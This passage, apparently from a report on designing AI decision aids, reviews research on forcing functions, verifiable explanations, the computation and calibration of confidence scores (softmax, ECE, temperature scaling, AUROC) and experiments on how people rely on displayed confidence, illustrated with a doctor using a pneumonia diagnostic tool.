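When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled people's success, but they would still have done much better without the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions, so it brought no overall gain. Forcing would be more useful in work where following a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

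Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing versions, so the button worked about as well as making people wait or answer first. This result doesn't support progressive disclosure, even though both involve a click. With their button, people had to look at the meal before they saw the AI's suggestion. The doctor's tool hides the evidence, so she reads "pneumonia" before she has formed her own view, which forcing is designed to prevent.

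Answering first may not always make people more independent. In the student-dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, it made them less independent, although the evidence was weak.

The more participants trusted a version and wanted to use it, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chooses its software by asking doctors which version they like could therefore end up with the one that misleads them most.

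Forcing also helped some people more than others. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Others went from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Mei and colleagues worry that forcing could add stress for the people who most want to hand a decision over, and recommend low-effort versions. For the doctor, that might mean typing one alternative diagnosis before the tool shows its own.

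### Details about the model and details about the case

If the doctor opens the detail layer, she might find information about the model, such as a chart of how much each symptom raised the pneumonia score. Or she might find information about the patient, such as the X-ray, the list of current drugs and a note about the missing blood test. Only the patient information gives her much chance of finding out that the answer is wrong, though designers describe both kinds as explaining it.

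One way to tell whether a detail helps is to ask whether it would look different if the answer were wrong. A chart of symptom weights would look just as orderly beside a mistaken diagnosis. But an X-ray showing an enlarged heart would fit a mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia much less well than it would fit the correct diagnosis.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify whether the AI's prediction is correct. On this view, an accurate account of the model's reasoning is not enough. The theory was meant to make sense of a confusing set of experiments in which explanations often failed to improve decisions. Fok argues that most of those explanations did not help people verify anything, which in the terms used above means their *d* was close to zero.

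Fok also distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome, where every acceptance of a wrong answer counts as a mistake, from judging it by the person's strategy, where the test is whether accepting the answer was reasonable given what the person could know. A doctor who skips a four-minute check on a tool that really is right 95% of the time will sometimes accept a wrong answer. Most experiments will count that as overreliance, but her strategy was still sound if the check would rarely have helped.

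Explanations that don't allow verification can do harm by making the tool look competent. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate, including questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. Buçinca and colleagues think people often treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of ability, without examining what it says.

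Their own meal task shows how this can happen. The explanation gave two figures for each suggested replacement, one for the reduction in carbohydrates and one for similarity of flavour. The AI's mistakes always came from failing to recognise the starchiest item on the plate, which led it to suggest sensible replacements for the wrong ingredient. People could not detect this error from the two figures. They could find it only by comparing the photograph with a separate list of the ingredients the AI had recognised and noticing what was missing from the list.

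This is much like the doctor's missing blood test, except that here the clue was on the first screen. In these cases, people who saw the suggestion right away answered correctly only 8% of the time. So moving a fact out of the detail layer is not enough if people still have to work out for themselves that something is missing.

### What explanations add to an answer

People usually see an answer and its explanation together, which makes it hard to know what each contributes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated them by revealing one at a time. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which the task is to find the missing panel in a pattern. Each person first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw its explanation, and could change their mind at every stage:

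| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. This is worrying for a detail layer, because someone who opens it and feels reassured may believe she has checked the answer when she has only read more about it.

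The explanations were either written by a language model or shown as a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. A second experiment compared these formats in separate groups of 20. All the groups with an AI did far better than people without one, but no form of additional information improved significantly on the AI's answer alone. People who read the language model's explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences could be due to chance.

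The third experiment had a different result. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, choosing the questions so that 60% of those answers were correct. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%. People who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%, better than the AI's 60%. They accepted more of its correct answers (89% versus 63%) and corrected more of its mistakes (48% versus 28%).

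Explanations are supposed to do this, but few experiments have found that they do. A plausible reason is that some explanations are easier to verify than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of a written argument against the text. A paragraph about shapes and rotations is harder to check against a picture, just as the written directions were harder to follow through a maze.

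That can't be the whole reason, though. Another group read explanations by human experts, taken from Bansal and colleagues, and scored only 55.5%, though those arguments should have been just as easy to compare with the question. The language model may have written more clearly, and participants did rate its explanations as clearer. With only 20 people in each group, the size of the advantage is also uncertain. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction, which looks like a mistake in one of the two. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

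Warren and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, which pointed to particular passages in the evidence documents. With or without these explanations, participants used roughly three quarters of the correct verdicts and a little over a third of the wrong ones. Participants who had explanations opened fewer documents, so they reached the same result with less reading. This helps someone short of time, but it does not improve their decisions.

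Participants in every group named the documents as useful more often than any other information. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI. It may well have, but every participant had that access, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. The documents could also mislead people. The researchers had removed the names of the documents' sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

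### Where checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations failed in many experiments because researchers had mostly studied tasks in which checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task. If someone has to read a passage to answer a question, an equally demanding explanation saves no work. On this account, the failures show that people won't do the same work twice, rather than that they ignore explanations. An explanation therefore has to make checking much easier than starting from scratch.

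Their most striking support comes from a small follow-up to the maze experiments. In one version, the AI's route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, so people do reject bad advice when they can see at a glance that it is bad.

But the display could turn the route blue only because the software knew where the walls were. A diagnostic tool that could detect its own errors that reliably could avoid making them. It can still mark problems it can detect without knowing the right diagnosis, such as a missing test result, a reading outside the normal range, or a document that contradicts its answer. A note about a missing blood test takes only seconds to read, so it is worth reading even if the doctor thinks the tool is almost always right.

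Other checks, such as comparing the diagnosis with years of admissions and nurses' notes, will take a long time wherever the designer puts the button. Fok thinks most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Predictions about the future are the clearest example. A university officer who reads that a student will probably drop out can check whether the grades on file are correct and whether the tool has overlooked an illness, but nothing in the file can prove the prediction wrong today. She has to decide how far to trust it, and often the only guide on the screen is the tool's own confidence score.

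## How a confidence score is computed, and what it loses

The 80% beside "pneumonia" starts out as several numbers, and only one of them reaches the doctor's screen.

### From raw numbers to a percentage

The simplest diagnostic tools use a classifier, a model that chooses one answer from a fixed list. Suppose the list is pneumonia, heart failure, a clot in the lung and bronchitis. From the patient's data, the model calculates a raw number for each diagnosis, known as a logit. A higher logit means a better fit with the patterns the model learned from past patients. Logits can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so the software converts them into percentages with the softmax formula:

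*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ₖ is the logit for diagnosis *k*, exp(*z*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *z*, and the sum covers every diagnosis on the list. The exponential makes all the numbers positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 100%.

| Diagnosis | Logit *z* | exp(*z*) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 3.0 | 20.09 | 80% |
| Heart failure | 1.0 | 2.72 | 11% |
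| Clot in the lung | 0.6 | 1.82 | 7% |
| Bronchitis | −0.6 | 0.55 | 2% |

The first screen shows the top row and leaves out the rest.

Only the gaps between the logits affect the result. If all four logits were lower by 5, the percentages would be the same. The formula always divides 100% among the diagnoses on the list, even when the patient has a disease that isn't on it.

### Checking the percentage

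Calibration has a formal definition, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write as follows:

P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

*Ŷ* is the tool's answer, *Y* is the true one, and *P̂* is the confidence score. In words, the tool is right in a share *p* of the cases with a score of *p*.

Nobody can check this exactly, because scores can take any value and few cases share the same one. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, such as all scores from 80% to 90%, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

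ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average score|

Suppose a tool gives 100 answers a confidence score of 90%, and 75 of them are right. It gives another 100 answers a score of 60%, and 60 of them are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.075.

The 60% scores are accurate and the 90% scores are 15 points too high, so the average error of 7.5 points matches neither group. A busy doctor is also least likely to check the high scores.

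The ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If 75 of the answers marked 60% had been right, the ECE would be 0.15, but putting all 200 answers in one bin would make it zero, because the scores that were too high and too low would cancel out. For this reason, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*, since it needs no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a lower score is better.

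### Correcting an overconfident score

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated. One likely reason was that after a network classified nearly all its training examples correctly, further training could still reduce its measured error by pushing its scores closer to 100%. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%.

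Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number *T* before applying the softmax. A *T* above 1 brings the percentages closer together. With *T* = 2, pneumonia falls from 80% to 55%, while heart failure rises to 20%, the clot to 16% and bronchitis to 9%. The order stays the same, so the tool gives the same diagnosis. Developers choose the *T* that best fits the outcomes of cases kept out of training. For the photograph network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.3%.

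More recent work also shows that calibration can improve with almost no change in accuracy. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) corrected a rain-forecasting network with isotonic regression, which fits a rising series of steps to the observed frequencies. This brought the forecast percentages much closer to how often it rained, reducing the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, but accuracy only rose from 79.5% to 79.7%.

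Developers have to make this correction before releasing the tool, because users rarely notice that it is needed. In an experiment reported in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), only about a quarter of the people who worked with an overconfident AI recognised that its scores were too high.

### Calibrated and still no help

A tool that shows 70% for every patient and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But a doctor with ten patients and time to check three can't use the tool to choose which three, because all ten have the same score.

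A second tool is also right 70% of the time, but it shows 90% for half of its patients and 50% for the other half, and both figures are accurate. It is no better calibrated than the first tool, but the doctor can now tell which patients need more of her attention.

Researchers measure this difference with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The tool that always shows 70% gets 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The tool with two scores gets about 0.74, and a tool that scored every right answer above every wrong one would get 1. A hospital that asks a supplier only about calibration could buy the tool that always shows 70%.

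### What the 80% leaves out about the patient

Suppose the pneumonia tool is calibrated and does separate good answers from bad. Its 80% can still describe very different situations.

One patient has a fever and a cough, which turned out to be pneumonia in four out of five similar past cases. The evidence is ambiguous, and a further test might settle the question. Another patient has a rare immune disorder, and the training data includes nobody like her. She also gets a score of 80%, but it comes from applying learned patterns to a case they may not fit. Ambiguity in the evidence is called aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty due to gaps in what the model has learned is called epistemic uncertainty. The doctor should order the test for the first patient, but should probably set the tool aside and call a specialist for the second. A good ECE doesn't rule out unreliable scores for patients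 with rare disorders, because there are too few of them to affect the average much.

The score also hides the missing blood test. Software often fills in a missing value with a typical one before calculating the score, so a patient with a normal result and a patient who never had the test can both get 80%. Even if the developers handle missing values well, the score averages over the test's possible results. Suppose the test comes back normal for three out of four patients like this one, which makes pneumonia 95% likely, and abnormal for the fourth, which makes it 35% likely. The average is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80%. That is a fair summary of the available data, but one test would move the score to either 95% or 35%.

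Corrupt data is worse, because the doctor may see no sign of the error. If someone has filed another patient's X-ray in this record, the tool calculates a valid score for the wrong patient.

The score also leaves out how likely the second diagnosis is. A top score of 45% might come with a second diagnosis at 43%, or with eleven others at 5% each. Developers can summarise the same percentages in ways that capture some of this. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) defines both the top probability and the margin, which is the gap between the two most likely diagnoses. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, which tests models on epilepsy cases, the confidence score is 1 minus the entropy, a measure of how evenly the percentages are spread. For the four diagnoses in the softmax table, the top probability is 80%, the margin is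 69 points, and the entropy-based score is 50%. A supplier could label any of these "confidence", but none of them shows the doctor that the alternatives include a clot.

She needs to know that because some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose that missing a clot does 30 times as much harm as an unnecessary scan. Scanning is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a clot is above 1 in 31, or about 3%. The chance in the softmax table is 7%, so she should order the scan even though pneumonia is far more likely. Nizri and colleagues make the same point with a couple planning an outdoor wedding, who may well move it indoors even if the chance of rain is only 30%. A forecast of "no rain, 70% confidence" contains the same information, but it draws attention to the more likely outcome when the couple is worried about rain.

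### When the average belongs to other patients

Calibration describes a group of past cases, and the doctor's current patient may not belong to that group. Guo and colleagues assumed that the cases used to fit the correction came from the same population as later cases. In a hospital, that assumption can become false within months.

A confidence score can become wrong when the mix of patients changes. Suppose the developers fitted the score in winter, and in summer pneumonia is half as common relative to the other diagnoses, though each disease still produces the same symptoms. A score of 80% in winter means the odds of pneumonia are four to one. In summer, the odds for a patient with the same findings are two to one, or 67%, but the tool still shows 80% unless somebody updates it. Symptoms, equipment and record-keeping can also change, and there is no simple correction for those changes.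 *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data shifted.

An average can also hide differences between groups within the original population. If a tool marks 1,000 cases as 80% and is right about 800 of them, its score is perfectly calibrated overall. But those cases could be 700 patients with no history of heart disease, for whom the tool is right 86% of the time, and 300 patients with such a history, for whom it is right 66% of the time. The score would then be too low for the first group and too high for the second. A doctor on a heart ward would mostly see patients for whom the score is 14 points too high.

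Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, found differences of this kind between medical specialties. They gave six language models 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer. Averaged across the models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

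These groups are sets of exam questions, not patients, and the study did not control for difficulty. With only 100 questions per specialty, some of the spread is probably chance. Boie and colleagues also suggest that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong answer in ten, which follows only if the gap comes from overconfidence. Their recommendation to report calibration separately for each specialty is still sound, because a pooled figure can't show whether specialties differ.

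Developers can correct the score for each group separately if they know which groups to look for and have enough cases. But the seventy-year-old woman belongs to many groups at once. She is over 65, takes several drugs and has been admitted before, and the hospital may have seen only a few patients who match her in every respect.

### Risk scores and similarity scores

Some tools show a risk score, which looks like a confidence score but doesn't estimate the chance that the tool's answer is right. It estimates how likely an event is, or how a case ranks against others. If a tool estimates a 10% risk of a clot and therefore answers "no clot", its confidence in that answer is 90%. If the risk score is a rank, 90 may mean only that the patient scored higher than 90% of other patients, which could be true even if no patient has a clot.

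A similarity score measures how closely two things match, such as two photographs of a face, or a patient's record and an earlier one. Its scale depends on the formula used to compare them. A score of 0.80 for two photographs doesn't mean that 80% of pairs with that score show the same person, unless someone has tested the scores and converted them to probabilities.

People often misread a high risk score because they overlook the base rate, which is how common the event is to begin with. Suppose a tool flags 90% of the patients who have a clot and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. The table shows what happens with 10,000 patients in a clinic where clots are rare and in one where they are common:

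| | 1% of patients have a clot | 20% of patients have a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clot | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 495 | 400 |
| Share of flagged patients who have a clot | 15% | 82% |

In the first clinic, the flagged patients are the riskiest 6%, so a "high risk" label would be accurate. But 85% of the flags are false alarms, the problem Parasuraman and Riley warned about.

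The tool may be working correctly. A calibrated risk score would average about 15% for these patients, and if a missed clot is as harmful as assumed above, 15% is enough to justify a scan. But it would be wrong to read "high risk" as "probably has a clot".

The same arithmetic applies to similarity scores. If one stranger in 10,000 looks enough like the person in a photograph to count as a match, a search through a million faces will return about 100 strangers, all with high similarity scores. At most one person in the results will be the person in the photograph.

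### How language models produce a score

Many newer tools use a language model, which writes its answer instead of choosing from a fixed list. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods of estimating such a model's confidence and groups them by whether they use token probabilities, the model's own rating, or agreement between repeated answers.

A token is a word or part of a word, and language models produce text one token at a time. At each step, the model applies a softmax over its entire vocabulary, which gives every token a probability. If the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, developers can use the probability of that letter as the confidence score. For a longer answer, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens, and often take the geometric mean so that long answers don't score lower just for being long.

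This method measures how likely a particular wording is, which can differ from how likely the answer is. For example, a model might give 45% to "pneumonia" and 35% to "community-acquired pneumonia". Neither phrase reaches 50%, although the model gives pneumonia 80% in total.

Developers can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They can get this rating from any model, including those whose owners don't release token probabilities. But the model generates the rating as text, so it may not match the model's internal probabilities.

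Developers measure agreement, often called self-consistency, by asking the model the same question many times with some randomness switched on. If 40 out of 50 answers are pneumonia, the score is 80%. This takes 50 times as much computing as one answer, and developers need a way to recognise when differently worded answers mean the same thing.

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the different confidence signals are not interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. A screen that shows "80%" without naming the method therefore omits information the doctor needs to interpret the number.

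### How well these scores match accuracy

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 and earlier on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. For all nine models, token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model, token probability had an AUROC of 0.87, against about 0.7 for stated confidence. GPT-3.5 typically rated its confidence at 100, though it got only about 60% of the answers right.

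These were single-letter answers, for which token probabilities are easiest to use. Kim and Kang (2026) found in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that the comparison between token probability and stated confidence can also depend on a technical choice that users never see. They took short answers that five small open models had already given to questions from four datasets, and calculated the same answer's token probability after different introductory text. When the text was just the question, the scores averaged 15%, with an AUROC of 0.57. When it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer, they averaged 73%, with an AUROC of 0.76. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 throughout. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the text clearly reversed which method ranked the answers better. Larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed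 the shift too.

*Just how sure are you?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that token probabilities also become less reliable after models are tuned to human preferences, a standard step in making a chatbot.

Older models' stated confidence was often almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, GPT-4o reported high confidence in 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones, so its scores would have given a nurse almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

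Newer models are better calibrated, though unevenly. In the test by Boie and colleagues, GPT-4o had the worst calibration, with an ECE of 0.127, compared with 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily give more trustworthy scores. Gemini 2.5 ranked second of the six models in accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth in calibration, with an ECE of 0.094.

ConfidenceBench tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them designed to be unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newest, so newer models don't necessarily score better. The Brier score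 depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and one volunteer's result is weak evidence of how models compare with people.

The same stated figure can be accurate for one model and far too high for another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models short questions about charts and tables:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Answers that were right |
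|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.3 | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.9 | 97.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 93.6 | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 97.8 | 84.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated here, but the questions were easy. In a harder test, six models had to find answers in a folder of financial documents that included irrelevant files, and they were right only 67.5% to 80.5% of the time. Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. He works for a company and is the paper's only author, and his own audit found that several conclusions depended on how the software graded the answers. It is still reasonable to warn buyers that good calibration on easy questions is weak evidence of good calibration on hard ones.

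A model can repeat the same mistake, so asking it a question many times may be a less objective test than it seems. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a computer science course had collected from three versions of GPT-4.1, with 50 answers to each question. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the full model's answers agreed in 77% of the results, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often and was slightly more accurate.

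GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, but a small check on three Claude models, including the newer Opus 4.7, also found overconfidence. Answers with more agreement were still right more often in every comparison. Agreement protects least against systematic errors. If a model overlooks clots in patients who have a cough, it will answer "pneumonia" all 50 times it is asked, and the confidence score will be 100%.

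Developers can train models to give better-calibrated scores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a method that reduced the ECE of stated scores averaged over agreeing answers. The ECE fell from about 18 points to 10 on the kinds of questions used in training, and from about 31 to 18 on other kinds. The method helped on both, but the error left on the other kinds was about as large as the original error on the kinds used in training.

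Even a recent model's confidence scores can be far too high and still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate its chance for each. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the problem statement was faulty. The model's estimates for the remaining 87 averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%).

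The estimates still had an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The ranking is uncertain because there were only nine solutions, some of which used related proofs. Unlike these estimates, the tool that always shows 70% is calibrated but can't rank anything. A mathematician could use the estimates to decide which problem to try first, but a doctor who saw "62%" beside a diagnosis would more likely take it as the chance that the diagnosis was right.

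## How people act on a displayed confidence score

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested confidence signals by putting 30 flight instructors in a moving simulator with a decision aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis can cause a stall.

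In a study of pilots using a decision aid, half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a confidence signal that changed with the situation. The second group had significantly fewer stalls, was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working, and judged the aid's accuracy better. Pilots can use an overall figure to decide how far to trust the aid in general, but not to identify which advice to doubt.

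Research on alarms supports the same idea. An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so its designer must choose one threshold and accept either many false alarms or many misses. A likelihood alarm has several levels, so a faint sign of trouble looks or sounds different from a near-certain one. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while monitoring a second display. Likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks and didn't necessarily add to their workload.

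### Better trust without better decisions

A confidence score can improve people's trust in an AI without improving their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had people predict others' incomes with an AI's help. Participants tended to accept predictions marked above 80% and doubt those marked below 60%. That is a sensible way to use a score, but the researchers found no evidence that it made the joint decisions more accurate.

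The likely reason is that people and the AI struggled with the same cases. As Nizri and colleagues put it in their summary of the study, the person has to know enough that the model doesn't to make up for its errors. Suppose the pneumonia tool marks 70 patients at 90% and 30 patients at 50%, and both scores are accurate. The doctor follows the tool on the first group and decides the other 30 cases herself:

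| Tool's score | Patients | Right if she follows the tool | Right if she gets half of the hard cases | Right if she gets 70% of the hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 15 | 21 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 78 | 84 |

The score identifies the right 30 patients for the clinician to review, whether or not she can help them. She improves the result only if she has information the tool lacks, such as what the patient told her or a nurse's note that the software can't read. Otherwise, she learns from a low score only that the case is difficult, which she may already know.

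### When the label misleads

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI's displayed confidence was sometimes the opposite of what it should have been. In the study, 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, which still made it useful, because people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of them.

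The researchers fixed the confidence labels in advance. On eight puzzles, the label matched the answer, so the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven, the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The remaining five had medium confidence.

| | Label matched correctness | Label did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after the advice | +20 points | +2 points |
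| Appropriate reliance (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Rated usefulness (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

The third and fourth rows compare harmful responses with good ones, so a value of 1 would mean that both were equally common. People who had started with the right answer usually kept it, even when the AI gave a wrong suggestion with high confidence. The larger failure was that people who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it when the AI gave the right one with low confidence. In this experiment, scores that were too low also did a lot of damage, although warnings about AI tend to focus on overconfidence.

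Fregosi and colleagues call the matched answers "calibrated" and the mismatched ones "miscalibrated", but calibration is a property of many answers taken together, not of a single answer. If a calibrated tool marks 100 answers at 90%, about ten of them should be wrong. This study would label all ten miscalibrated.

The experiment therefore varies whether confidence tracked correctness, which is closer to what the AUROC measures. In the matched set, high confidence always meant the tool was right and low confidence always meant it was wrong. In the mismatched set, this was reversed. Real tools fall between these extremes, so a hospital that recalibrates its software shouldn't expect to gain the full 18 points that separate the two sets.

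The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. The article doesn't report how much of the advice in each set was right, and a set with more right advice would leave people more room to improve.

Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87), although nobody told them which suggestions were right. That difference is about five times the gap between matched and mismatched advice. A supplier that asks users how helpful its tool is could raise their ratings by displaying higher confidence scores.

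### High confidence makes a case feel easier

People can follow a high confidence score even when it is unreliable. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people recruited online to accept or reject loan applications. Most saw a real model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. Some also saw one of four types of explanation.

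After a practice session with feedback, participants judged eight applications without feedback. Confidence scores ranged from 9% to 43% for the low-confidence cases and from 68% to 85% for the high-confidence cases. High confidence more than tripled the odds that a participant would agree with the model. Participants also rated the high-confidence cases as easier on a single seven-point question.

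Cau and Spano chose the cases so that the model would be wrong more often than usual. Its advice was right on two of four applications when its confidence was high and on three of four when its confidence was low. Participants were therefore more inclined to follow the less accurate half of the advice, and they found the work easier when they did. This is another reason not to treat a low mental load rating as proof that a display is good.

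The score also affected what people paid attention to. They ranked the information about the AI as more important than the explanation when the model's confidence was high, and ranked the two about equally when it was low. A high score may make the detail layer seem less worth reading, which is risky if the score is wrong.

However, people were more accurate on the high-confidence applications in an exploratory analysis that accounted for whether the model was right. There were only eight applications, so this may reflect which loans happened to be in each group.

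### Errors of ten points

Most faulty scores are off by less than the labels in the puzzle experiment, and are harder to spot. Li and colleagues tested an error of ten percentage points. Participants identified whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, and were right about 65% of the time on their own. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence score was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in a third.

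The first experiment, with 126 people, began with ten practice photographs and no feedback. Afterwards, most people in the groups with the wrong scores thought the AI's confidence was about right. They trusted it about as much as the group with accurate scores did, and then did worse on the next 30 photographs.

In a second experiment, another 126 people read before the practice round that their AI was "unconfident", "well-calibrated" or "overconfident". They also learned the right answer after each practice photograph, and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About three quarters of those shown faulty scores now recognised the fault.

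| Average score (AI right 70% of the time) | Warning and feedback | Advice adopted | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

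A confidence score only ten points too high removed more than a third of the benefit of having the AI. A warning reduced overreliance, but people then rejected more of the good advice, and their accuracy hardly changed.

Participants who were warned about the AI's confidence drew too broad a conclusion and also lost trust in its predictions, which were as accurate as before. Those who learned that their AI was better than its scores suggested didn't use it significantly more. Li and colleagues suggest that we may read overconfidence in a machine as arrogance and a lack of confidence as a lack of skill, much as we do with coworkers.

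The warning's wording may have contributed. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice the real one. A participant who took the example literally would have corrected too much. A more exact warning, such as "answers marked 80% are right about 70% of the time", might work better. We also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback, because everyone in the second experiment got both.

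Fregosi and colleagues think their participants may have sensed mismatches without being able to explain them, because the participants rated matched advice as slightly more useful. The photograph experiment makes it harder to believe that people can generally do this, since most of its participants answered incorrectly when asked explicitly about the AI's confidence.

### After a few confident mistakes

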